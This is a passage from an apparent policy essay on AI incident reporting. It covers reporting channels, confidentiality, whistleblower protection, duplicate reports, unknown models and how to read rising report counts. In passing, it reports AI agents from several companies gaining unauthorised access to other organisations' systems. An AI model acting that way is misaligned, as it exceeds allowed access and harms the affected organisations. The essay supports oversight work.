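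Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University have proposed a system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. This suits open-weight models better than relying on developers alone, because nobody can know in advance who will notice the misuse. But it needs staff to sort through the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information as one of the choices California has to make early.

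Victims have more reason to report when reporting helps them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person they depict. The victim doesn't have to know who made the image or which model they used. But these requests go to platforms, so a regulator would have to collect anonymised totals from each platform to see whether the problem was growing.

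Researchers may notice a flaw in an open-weight model before anyone exploits it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting such flaws and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. It also proposes a central system to send reports to every affected company, since the same flaw often appears in several models. Publishing details of a flaw in an open-weight model could help people misuse copies already downloaded, so the first warning may need to go only to hosting sites and companies that use the model.

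Companies that rent out computing power could report customers who use it to harm others. They usually know who pays the bill but not what a customer's software is doing, and hospitals and businesses rely on that privacy. Their reports could help most with the largest open-weight models, which need hardware that few people own, but would not cover someone who runs a small image model on a laptop.

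Other proposals would mainly increase scrutiny of developers. A proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Auditors might have caught the early signs at OpenAI, but they would learn little about misuse of downloaded copies.

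### Confidentiality and protection from lawsuits

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. This encourages companies to include details that could embarrass them or help attackers. But customers and journalists cannot pressure a company over a report they never see. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts learned a lot by discussing the Hugging Face intrusion in public. One compromise would be to keep a report confidential while the danger lasts, then publish a version without the sensitive details.

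Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to share reports more widely, because a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to act on them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing financial-regulatory platform to send confidential reports to other states.

Protection from lawsuits for those who report incidents must not cover the harmful conduct itself. US aviation has a workable model. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's safety reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could protect a hosting site from lawsuits over an honest but mistaken report without protecting a developer whose negligence caused the incident.

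Employees need a different kind of protection. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, which might have helped an OpenAI employee who was worried by the signs in May. Neither measure helps when a person misuses a model alone at home, because there are no colleagues to report it.

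### Duplicate reports and unknown models

Several organisations may report the same event. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR could each have reported the July intrusion, and a regulator that only counted reports would have recorded three incidents. To avoid this, the regulator would need dates and other details to match reports. But Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to anonymise and combine their reports, which would make matching harder. A company could instead give the regulator the details in confidence, and the regulator could remove them before publishing its totals.

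Identifying the model is often harder than matching the reports. Testing whether one model descends from another requires access to the suspect model, and a victim usually has only a picture, a recording or a message. Reporting forms should therefore accept "unknown" as the model's name. If they required a name, people would probably guess a famous model, and its developer would also appear responsible for misuse of competitors' models.

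Even when the model is known, a report can be wrong about who used it. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. ESET could identify the model because the code named it. But the program was a research prototype from New York University, which the researchers had uploaded to a public malware-scanning service during testing. ESET had correctly described a working program, but no criminal had used it. Unless someone corrected the entry, an incident register would still list the prototype as an attack.

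### What a rise in reports means

When more people can report incidents, the number of reports will probably rise even if the number of incidents doesn't. Suppose there are 100 incidents in the first year, and people report 20 per cent of them. The next year there are 80, but a new form and better legal protection raise the share reported to 50 per cent. Reports double from 20 to 40, although incidents have fallen by a fifth.

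Reports of AI-related abuse material can rise without people using AI to make more of it. NCMEC received about 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, and Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the 2025 total had exceeded a million. The vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material when it scanned data intended for training its AI models. Amazon said it had deliberately set a low scanning threshold, which produced many false positives. NCMEC said it could do little with Amazon's reports because they did not include the material's source.

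Public incident lists have a similar weakness. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, using a database that relies largely on news stories. Incidents probably did increase as more people used AI, but journalists were also paying more attention. After OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion, Anthropic and Meta publicised that their own agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident from May. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in late summer, even though at least one of these incidents was months old.

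A regulator can partly correct for this by recording when each incident happened, not just when someone reported it. It can also track very serious incidents separately, because deaths and major outages are hard to hide. For companies that run their own models, it can measure the share of incidents that the company reports before an outsider does. If that share rises while serious harm stays level, companies are probably becoming more open.

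Analysts can use duplicate reports to help estimate how many incidents nobody reports, with a method that biologists developed to count wild animals. Suppose victims report 60 incidents in a year and researchers report 40, with 12 appearing in both sets. The researchers found a fifth of the incidents that victims reported. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total would be 200. The two groups together reported 88 different incidents, so about 112 would have gone unreported. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous cases, such as fakes of famous people.
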